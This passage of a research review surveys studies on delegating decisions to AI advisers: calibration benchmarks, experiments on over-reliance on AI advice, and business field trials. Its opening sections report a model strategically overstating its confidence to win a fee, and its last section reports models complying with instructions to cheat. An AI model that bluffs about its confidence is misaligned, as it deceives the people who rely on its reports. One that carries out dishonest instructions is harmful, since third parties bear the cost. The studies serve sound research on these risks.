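When a delegate reports low confidence and the task goes to someone else, no failure is added to its record, even if it would have failed. Its record therefore covers only the tasks that somebody trusted it to do. A system that succeeded in nine tasks out of ten may be good at everything, or humans may have handled all the difficult cases.

Distrust can also sustain itself, because a delegator who thinks the delegate too unreliable to use never sees a result that could change her mind. Arghal and colleagues assume that she considers only the current round, but note that a more far-sighted delegator would sometimes delegate just to learn about the delegate. A company can test an AI system's demand forecasts cheaply by having its staff make forecasts too and comparing both with actual sales. It can't test advice on a merger this way if it decides against the deal,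 because it never sees how the deal would have turned out.

### A language model in the game

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the delegate's place. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which is well behind the best current models. They told it that its payoff was 0.10 if the user delegated to it and 0 otherwise, that it was a "strategic" agent, and that such an agent's report need not match its true chance of success. They also told it that its true chance was 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. Because the model had been given these odds, it couldn't overstate them by misjudging its own ability. The user in this game would need a 60% chance of success to delegate.

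Arghal and colleagues prompted the model 4,000 times to work out its expected payoff from each report, now and in the next round, and then choose one. They varied how much the user trusted the model and how much the first round counted. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

When the best policy in theory was to bluff on every hard task, the model did so only 72% of the time, mainly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its own reputation was. A model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately might therefore bluff more often, but nobody has tested a stronger model in the same game.

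The rate of bluffing varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions. The published headline figure is the lowest of these.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated what the bluffing would cost a delegator. They measured this against the gains from delegation, meaning what an honest delegate would earn her beyond doing everything herself. If she took every report at face value, she would lose 68% of those gains. If she knew exactly how often the model bluffs, she could recover 29% of that loss. She would still forgo about 48% of the gains, because "high" no longer tells her which tasks are easy, and no amount of sophistication can restore that information. (The calculation assumes that the model always bluffs in the second round, which the experiment didn't test.)

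If every delegate were fee-seeking, a trusting delegator would be better off without AI unless at least 64% of the delegates had high ability. Even if all of them did, she would lose 36% of the gains.

In a further test the model had to judge its own chances. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions once in the ordinary way and once inside the game:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
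|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Right when it stated 90% or more | 87% | 74% |
| Extra confidence on right answers over wrong ones | 29 points | 14 points |

The model was already overconfident by about 10 points when it had nothing to gain, and the game doubled that gap. Part of the increase came from worse answers, which Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. The last row matters more to a delegator because it measures how well the model's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. The game halved that measure.

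### How far this carries over to deployed advisers

In the experiment behind the 56% figure, Arghal and colleagues gave the model a fee, told it to maximise that fee and all but told it that lying was allowed. A company's adviser normally has no such instruction, so the figure doesn't estimate how often commercial advisers bluff. The experiment shows that a model will overstate its confidence if it has this motive, but not whether deployed models have it. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human approval can produce the motive without anyone designing it in. That depends on whether training makes models seek reward, a question with its own body of evidence.

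The game's two-round format matters less than it seems to, because the second round can represent everything the delegate still hopes to earn. The more important difference is that strategic failures take longer to appear. In the game, the delegator sees a failure before she decides again, but a failed market entry may take three years to show, and by then the company may have renewed the contract several times or changed supplier. A delegate that expects to be gone by then is in the same position as one in the last round, where a fee-seeking delegate has no reason to hold back.

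One possible remedy is to reward the delegate for accurate forecasts using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating its true belief. In the best-known rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%.

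But if the delegator's threshold is 70%, the delegate only has to state 70%. Its expected penalty is then 0.25, only 0.01 more than if it told the truth, so even a small benefit from being chosen outweighs the difference. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such scoring rules can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. A delegator can partly avoid this problem by asking a system that won't get the job. She can also copy their mathematics test by asking the same system twice, once without mentioning that it might carry out the plan.

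### Guessing without a motive

A system can also be overconfident when it has nothing to gain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions about subjects such as business, law and health, and lets them decline to answer. The guessing rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

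A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. The firm also publishes each model's share of right answers and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. From these one can work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

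Fable answers far more questions correctly than Argon, but it is also far more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. If a declined question counts as neither gain nor loss, Argon is the better choice only when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. This is often the case for strategic decisions.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 15% on an earlier version of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own "hallucination rate" for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% when it announced the model and 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51%, so the two companies must be measuring different things. Artificial Analysis had measured 92% for Astra's predecessor, so the tendency to guess can change sharply from one release to the next. A delegator who has learned how far to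 trust one version has to learn it again for the next.

Between releases, a delegator can correct for plain miscalibration more easily than for bluffing. If a system's 90% claims come true 74% of the time, the delegator can read "90%" as 74%, as long as the error stays the same. A fee-seeking system's error changes with what it stands to gain, so a correction learned on routine questions may fail on a large contract. Artificial Analysis's test includes no fee, so a low guessing rate there doesn't show that a system won't bluff to win one. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% guessing rate isn't evidence that it has a motive to mislead.

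### Forecasts and open-ended judgement

Strategic decisions depend on what will happen, and models' stated confidence seems less reliable for predictions than for questions whose answers are already known. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on predicting scientific developments. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated when they could choose from a list of possible answers, but all the models were overconfident when they had to predict whether or when something would happen. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 also leaned towards yes and the older GPT-4o towards no. After correction for this, each was right about half the time, no better than chance. Newer models may do better, but a delegate that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions may still be overconfident on open ones.

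Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its estimate for each. After excluding 13, they asked it to solve the rest. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there was a 71% chance that the solved one had the higher estimate, compared with 50% for guessing. A delegator with several projects could use such a ranking to decide which to hand over first, without relying on the percentages themselves.

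Models that predict equally well can differ in how reliable their stated confidence is. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches, none of which could have been in the training data. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and in how honestly they assessed their own performance. A company that chose an AI adviser by accuracy alone would miss these differences.

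None of these studies measured calibration on strategic decisions, where results are few and late compared with the 104 that football produced in a few weeks. A company can ask its adviser for dated predictions that a strategy depends on, such as whether the main competitor will cut its price within six months. Over a few years, that could yield enough results to check the adviser's confidence in such predictions, but not its confidence in the strategy as a whole.

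## Laboratory experiments on people who take AI advice

Measuring an adviser's calibration helps a delegator only if the delegator then relies on good advice more than on bad. Researchers have tested whether people do this in experiments where the experimenters control how often the AI is wrong. Most participants were students or people recruited online who answered short questions, but managers and consultants took part in two of the studies.

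### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reported three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Every participant answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

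In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 25 points better and 14 points worse than working alone (Shaw and Nave's summary gives 15 for the second difference).

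Because the gain was larger than the loss, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. On these figures, a chatbot helps if it is right more than about 36% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep control of the reasoning. An older term, automation bias, refers to the specific errors people make when they rely on automated aids, such as missing a problem because no alarm sounded or acting on a wrong recommendation.

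The experiments can't show how much thought anyone gave to an answer. Someone who had already settled on the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as surrendering. More than half of the answers were wrong even without the chatbot, so this probably happened often. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than how often people followed wrong advice.

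Reports differ on that second figure. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, which is from the first experiment alone (79.8%). Across all three experiments, the figure is 73.2%, partly because some people in the third had reasons to be more careful. Both percentages count only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. People consulted it about half the time, so in the first experiment they accepted a wrong answer on roughly 42% of the questions where the chatbot would have given one.

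### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them only 30 seconds per question. When people answered without the chatbot, they got 46.9% of questions right with no timer and 32.6% with one. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the timer got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, these timed users did better than untimed people without it, but they had chosen to rely on the chatbot and may have differed from the others to begin with.

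The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when people had asked for it | 20% | 42% |
| Right without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
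| How often the chatbot must be right to help | 31% | 53% |

The last row follows from the three above it. Payment and feedback made people better at rejecting bad advice, but also better at solving the puzzles themselves, so the chatbot had to be more accurate to help them. When it was wrong, they still did 19 points worse than without it.

Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so nobody can tell which one caused the result. This gap matters for strategic decisions because executives have plenty of money at stake but rarely learn quickly whether they were right.

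### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who don't know enough to decide can often wait. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to wait. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so its accuracy could not justify following its advice.

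In an experiment with 310 people, those without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask it declined 3%. A later experiment with 812 people also measured confidence. The table compares its results, without money at stake, with those of Shaw and Nave's first experiment:

| Experiment | Access to AI | Answers that were right | Average confidence (0–100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
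| Shaw and Nave | No | 46% | 65 | 19 |
| Shaw and Nave | Yes, wrong half the time | 51% | 77 | 26 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | 28% | 30 | 2 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Yes, nearly always wrong | 10% | 76 | 66 |

A confidence rating isn't exactly a probability, so the gaps are only a rough measure of overconfidence. Still, better answers justified about half the rise in confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiment, and none of it in the other experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

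Financial incentives helped a little. In one version, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. People with the AI were right 17% of the time but declined only 2% of the questions, so they lost about 6 cents per question. Those without it lost about 1 cent. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payments before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

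In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and office programs. The effect was about the same, with 7% declining when they saw advice and 39% when they didn't.

These results measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often they will get it. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether people become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct.

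### Whether people notice a bad adviser

A delegator who trusts an adviser too much at first might learn to trust it less after seeing its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser that argued for the answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

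In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the adviser. On the fifth question, the adviser disagreed with every student. Among students who had seen it get the first four questions right, 95% switched to its answer. Even among those who had seen it get all four wrong, 61% switched. Jones and colleagues had picked a fifth question that each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

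Without feedback, people didn't learn to tell the advisers apart. The adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. They note that business decisions rarely bring feedback as prompt and clear as the students got.

The students who got feedback noticed that the bad adviser was often wrong, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated "it made errors" at 5.7 and the true explanation, "someone told it to argue for wrong answers", at 5.9. A delegator in this position knows that something is wrong but can't tell whether the adviser is incompetent or disloyal. The two call for different responses, since an incompetent adviser may still be useful for easier questions.

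In the fourth experiment, AI advisers also persuaded participants more often than human advisers did (83% of the time versus 65%). However, people don't always act on the advice of an adviser they trust more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations were the same in all three groups. Perhaps people are harder to persuade when a choice depends on their own values than when it has a correct answer.

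### Consultants and executives

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment that came closer to strategic work. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and GPT-4, which was then the most capable model and is now long outdated. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks that look equally hard but where it does harm.

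About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market, from first ideas to a launch plan. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the subtasks, worked 25% faster and gave answers that human graders rated higher.

The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the right answer also depended on details in interviews with company insiders. GPT-4 tended to miss this when it simply received the instructions and the files. The consultants' results were:

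| | Right recommendation | Coherence of the written advice, as graded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and training in how to use it | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The difference in accuracy between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance, but the training didn't protect participants. A chief executive who judged the advice by its coherence would have favoured the groups that were wrong more often.

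The researchers had searched for a task at which GPT-4 would fail, and current models might solve it easily, so the 2023 results no longer show where AI advice is unreliable. The more lasting finding is that experienced consultants couldn't tell that GPT-4 was unreliable on this task, even though it resembled their daily work.

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants first saw a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed it in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

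The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, it turned out that ChatGPT had made forecasts less accurate and discussion had made them more accurate.

This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the nearly 300 forecasts were all of one share price and could be checked against only one outcome. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the same forecasts would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. The model also had no current market data, which many newer systems do have.

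The evidence on overconfidence depends less on luck. People were more likely to give forecasts with decimals after consulting ChatGPT, and less likely to after talking to peers. The researchers took decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but some people may have copied a precise figure from the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of missing a discussion with peers. Executives could consult both, as Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend.

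### People also reject good advice

An older worry is that people trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency the researchers called "algorithm aversion". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in other tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice they receive, when moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

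Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment also often failed to use good advice. When the chatbot had the right answer, they still got 29% of the questions wrong, mostly because they hadn't asked it. Those who did ask rejected the right answer only 7% of the time.

These findings are consistent if people trust AI advice at first and then react strongly to errors they can see. Jones and colleagues found that trust in AI advisers was initially high and fell only when people learned that the advice was wrong. A company could therefore rely too much on a system while its failures stay hidden, then drop it after the first public failure, even though one failure is weak evidence about its reliability.

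Following advice without checking it can also be reasonable. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's work, says that deferring to AI "may be entirely rational" where it is more accurate than people. Participants had no reason to suspect someone had rigged the chatbot. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% when working alone.

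The artificially high error rates exaggerate the average harm from following AI advice, but they don't account for how poorly people distinguished good advice from bad. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed 93% of the right answers they asked for and 80% of the wrong ones, so their own scrutiny made them only 13 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer.

It's unclear whether executives would do better with a real strategy. They have more at stake and more time, and they can ask colleagues. But they can't check a plan to enter a new market by adding two numbers, as anyone can with the price of a ball.

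### Whether reliance weakens managers' judgement

All these experiments measured what people did within a single session. Managers who rely on AI for years may also become worse at judging for themselves. *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues, appeared online in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which managers build through experience, reflection and dealing with people.

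In the model, as the University of Bath summarises it, the outcome depends on the conditions in which a manager uses AI. Under intense time pressure, she takes its answer as a shortcut, so she asks fewer questions, hears fewer views and learns less at first hand. This leaves her more dependent on the system next time. If she knows she will have to justify her decision to others, the same tool can improve her judgement, because AI systems often explain their answers poorly and she has to work out the missing reasons herself.

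Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, stresses that this model still needs testing. Of the model's two conditions, accountability has more experimental support. Marcoccia and colleagues cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that making people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot no more often with a 30-second timer than without one, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% with the timer, 75% without). But in an analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure.

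Neither finding shows a lasting loss of skill. The closest evidence comes from a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). Shaw and Nave cite it as a sign that repeated reliance on AI can make doctors worse at the job without it. The study was observational, so other changes could explain the decline in performance, and nobody has yet followed managers in the same way.

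## Experiments on whether delegators gain or lose

Several research teams have measured whether people who delegate decisions to an AI end up better or worse off, using bargaining profits, business revenues and experts' ratings of strategies. These measures are more direct than experiments with puzzles and film trivia, which can show how readily people follow bad advice but not whether they gain or lose by delegating. The results depend heavily on who delegates and what they delegate.

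### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with chips of several colours. A chip's value differs from player to player, and players know only their own values. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have gained.

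A swap can benefit both sides, so each group has a maximum total gain it could reach with perfect trading. In an earlier study with the same rules, groups without AI reached 54% of that maximum. Groups of only AI agents reached about 60% in simulations. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model that newer models have long surpassed.

Each group played three games in random order: one with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate. The same agent powered all three. Players chose on every turn whether to use the agent. If they handed a turn to the delegate, they could not change or veto its move.

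Access to the delegate raised a group's result by 8.4 percentage points over groups without AI, compared with 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. But when Zhu and colleagues asked people which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Many who preferred the adviser liked keeping control.

Zhu and colleagues call the group's gain from the delegate significant in their summary, which is a little too strong. If the delegate made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. But they compared three kinds of help with the baseline, which makes a chance result more likely, and after they corrected for this the figure rose to 10%, above the usual cut-off of 5%. The groups without AI also came from the earlier study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to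 work with or without the delegate.

The results for individual players are weaker still. Players without AI earned an average of 17.9% of the group's maximum. In the delegate games, players who let the AI make at least one proposal earned 20.1%, and players who never did earned 21.8%. The players who never delegated therefore seem to have gained more, though neither group's gain is statistically reliable. Zhu and colleagues also estimate a larger gain of 4.3 points for the delegators, but they calculate it by dividing the average gain among all players by the share who used the delegate, which assumes that the other players gained nothing.

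It's also unclear why the bystanders did well. The delegate may have made offers that were better for everyone, or the people who declined its help may already have been better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues think self-selection explains at least part of the result. In the adviser games, players also received many good AI-assisted offers, but those who didn't use the AI for proposals did no better than people in groups without AI.

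### Did people water down good proposals?

Zhu and colleagues blame the adviser's poor results on a "human filter". Without help, people proposed relatively small trades and favored one-for-one swaps, which look fair but leave value unclaimed. They asked the adviser for a proposal 55% of the time, then changed 29% of its suggestions, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. The coach had even less influence. Only 30% of its users changed their offer after its criticism, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first choice 96% of the time.

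This filter probably did some harm, but the figures on completed trades suggest that editing was a small part of the story:

| | Adviser games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted trades | 158 | 160 |
| Average gain to the two traders | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| Trades proposed without AI | 157 | 186 |
| Average gain to the two traders | 2.68 | 3.11 |

Multiplying these figures gives the delegate games about 179 more units of value than the adviser games, with nearly nine tenths of the difference coming from trades that people proposed by themselves. Those trades involved no AI suggestion that players could have watered down. Players also didn't use the delegate more often than the adviser. The delegate's advantage therefore comes mostly from unassisted trades, the part of the experiment that self-selection could explain.

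The design also put the adviser at a disadvantage. The AI took more than ten seconds to answer in a sixty-second turn, which left people less time to consider its advice, whereas the delegate acted directly. Players also didn't know whether an offer came from a person or an AI, and they might have been more suspicious of the delegate's unusual offers if they had known.

Preferring the adviser was still reasonable, because the experimenters deliberately did not tell participants that the AI was better than people at this game. Someone who doesn't know how good a delegate is has a reason to keep a veto, even if she would have earned more without one.

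### Business advice in Kenya

Participants in the trading game could lose at most part of a small bonus. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *Management Science*) tested AI advice on people whose own businesses were at stake.

In 2023, Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, who had food stalls, poultry farms, computer shops and similar businesses. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers gave 322 owners, chosen at random, a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. These owners could ask it anything about their business, as often as they liked. One coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay. The other 318 owners received a standard business guide, which hardly any of them seem to have used.

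On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the experiment may have gained over 15%, while those below the median lost nearly 10%. The loss is better established than the gain because, after correction for multiple comparisons, chance would produce a loss this large about 2% of the time and a gain this large about 9% of the time. Otis and colleagues planned this comparison before they saw the results, so they didn't find the pattern by trying many splits.

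The owners reported their own revenues and profits, so those who received the free tool may have overstated their results to please the researchers. The business guide was partly a safeguard against this, because it gave both groups something. A wish to please also would not explain why the weaker owners reported losses.

In a later draft, Otis and colleagues checked whether the weaker owners had asked worse questions or received worse answers, which could have explained the result, and found no such differences. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and the average owner received about two dozen suggestions. The researchers also trained a program to identify from owners' questions which businesses had been doing well, but it did no better than guessing.

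The owners differed in which advice they acted on. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 51% of those with it. This could explain their losses, because a price cut that doesn't attract more customers lowers revenue. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One started renting out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another found other sources of power to use during blackouts.

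This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the results themselves. Otis and colleagues randomly assigned which owners got the assistant, but the owners chose which advice to follow, and the researchers explored the owners' messages only after finding the unexpected split. The weaker owners might instead have recognised the better ideas but lacked the money or skill to carry them out.

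Their explanation also changed from one draft to the next. Otis and colleagues' first draft (2023) and a revision from February 2024 both blamed the losses on weaker owners asking for help with harder problems:

| Version | Stronger owners | Weaker owners | Why the weaker owners lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Just over 20% better | Roughly 10% worse | They asked about harder tasks |
| February 2024 | Just over 15% better | About 8% worse | They asked about harder tasks |
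| Later draft | Just over 15% better | About 8% worse | They acted on different advice |
| Published | "May have" gained over 15% | Nearly 10% worse | They acted on different advice |

Both effects kept the same direction in every revision, but the estimated difference between the two groups shrank from 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 drafts to just over 0.20 in the published version. The revisions also dropped the first explanation, that hard questions were the problem. A delegator could have handled that problem by keeping the AI away from such questions. If the problem is instead choosing among suggestions, she needs help when she decides what to do.

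### Field experiments since GPT-4

A better model than GPT-4 might give weaker owners fewer harmful ideas to choose from. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments at a large online retailer, where adding AI to several workflows raised sales in the short run. Smaller and newer sellers seemed to benefit more than established ones, the reverse of the Kenyan pattern, though the estimates are imprecise. However, the retailer used AI within set processes and did not ask each seller to work out a strategy from a list of suggestions.

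*Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment on 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest did, particularly in product development and strategy. Many firms therefore don't know where AI could help them, which is a different problem from not knowing which of its recommendations to follow.

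An assistant's design may matter as much as the model behind it. The Kenyan assistant answered each question with three to five ideas and left the owner to choose. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, compares it to a brainstorming engine. He mentions that Otis later tried a differently designed assistant on similar owners and got "quite different" results, but he gives no figures.

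### Matching the system to the manager

*Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Strategy Science*, tests design more directly. It presents Aristotle, an AI system that guides managers through a method of making strategy in which they spell out why a plan should work and then test those reasons. The full system has ten specialised assistants, but the experiment used a simplified version with three: one proposed theories, one coached the manager, and one decided which of the other two should answer.

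In December 2024, the researchers asked 976 managers to plan a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan and estimated its chance of success. They then revised it alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with the three assistants, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated every plan without knowing who had used which system. Compared with managers who revised alone, the changes were:

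| | With GPT-4o | With the three assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | No clear change |
| Experts' rating of quality, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | No clear change |

On average, the specialised system made managers more optimistic without improving their plans. Ordinary GPT-4o improved the plans and raised managers' estimates of success only slightly. The managers were already optimistic before any AI was involved, giving their startups a 63% chance of success on average.

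The assistants' effects differed between kinds of managers. Among the 184 participants with at least ten years of managerial experience, the three assistants raised the quality rating by 0.42. Among the 113 participants with doctorates, they raised participants' own estimates of success by 8.4 points but did not clearly improve quality. About 64% of the people with doctorates who used this system asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. Across the whole experiment, people who asked a single question were more likely to delegate the entire task to the AI than to ask it to evaluate or refine their own work.

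The researchers conclude that success depends on "user-system-problem fit", meaning that an AI system's design has to suit both its user and the problem. They say experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but those managers' confidence in their plans also rose, by 0.39 on a seven-point scale. Better plans may have justified some of that increase.

The evidence for fit is weak in other ways too. Experienced managers also improved by 0.20 with GPT-4o, and the groups are too small to show that the three assistants were better for them. The researchers compared several groups on eight outcomes, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. Everyone worked on the same problem, so the "problem" part of the idea is untested. But the results resemble the Kenyan ones in that people with a better business record or more practical experience got more out of open-ended AI help,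 though a doctorate didn't have the same effect.

### When other people bear the cost

A delegator can also gain because someone else loses. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this using die rolls. Participants saw the result of a roll in private, reported a number and earned one cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, honest reporting earns 35 cents on average, while always reporting a six earns 60.

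In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a program to do it. Their honesty depended on how they gave the instructions:

| How people reported | Stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

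In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and those who did were about as dishonest as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without stating it explicitly.

This worry applies to strategic decisions because delegators usually give an AI strategist a goal and leave the methods open. A property company can ask an AI to raise rents without mentioning collusion. Köbis and colleagues cite a rental pricing algorithm, advertised by its sellers as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price-fixing.

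In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask AI agents to cheat more than they asked human agents to. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time, but human agents were much more likely to report honestly, even though they earned more by complying.

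The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each instruction. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. Current models may refuse more often than these older ones, but an organisation could hardly write a specific ban for every dishonest method an AI strategist might come up with.

The AI agents in this experiment did what their delegators wanted, which caused problems for everyone else. A company that replaces a human deputy with an AI system may lose someone who would have refused an improper order, and it may not realize this until a regulator notices the problem.

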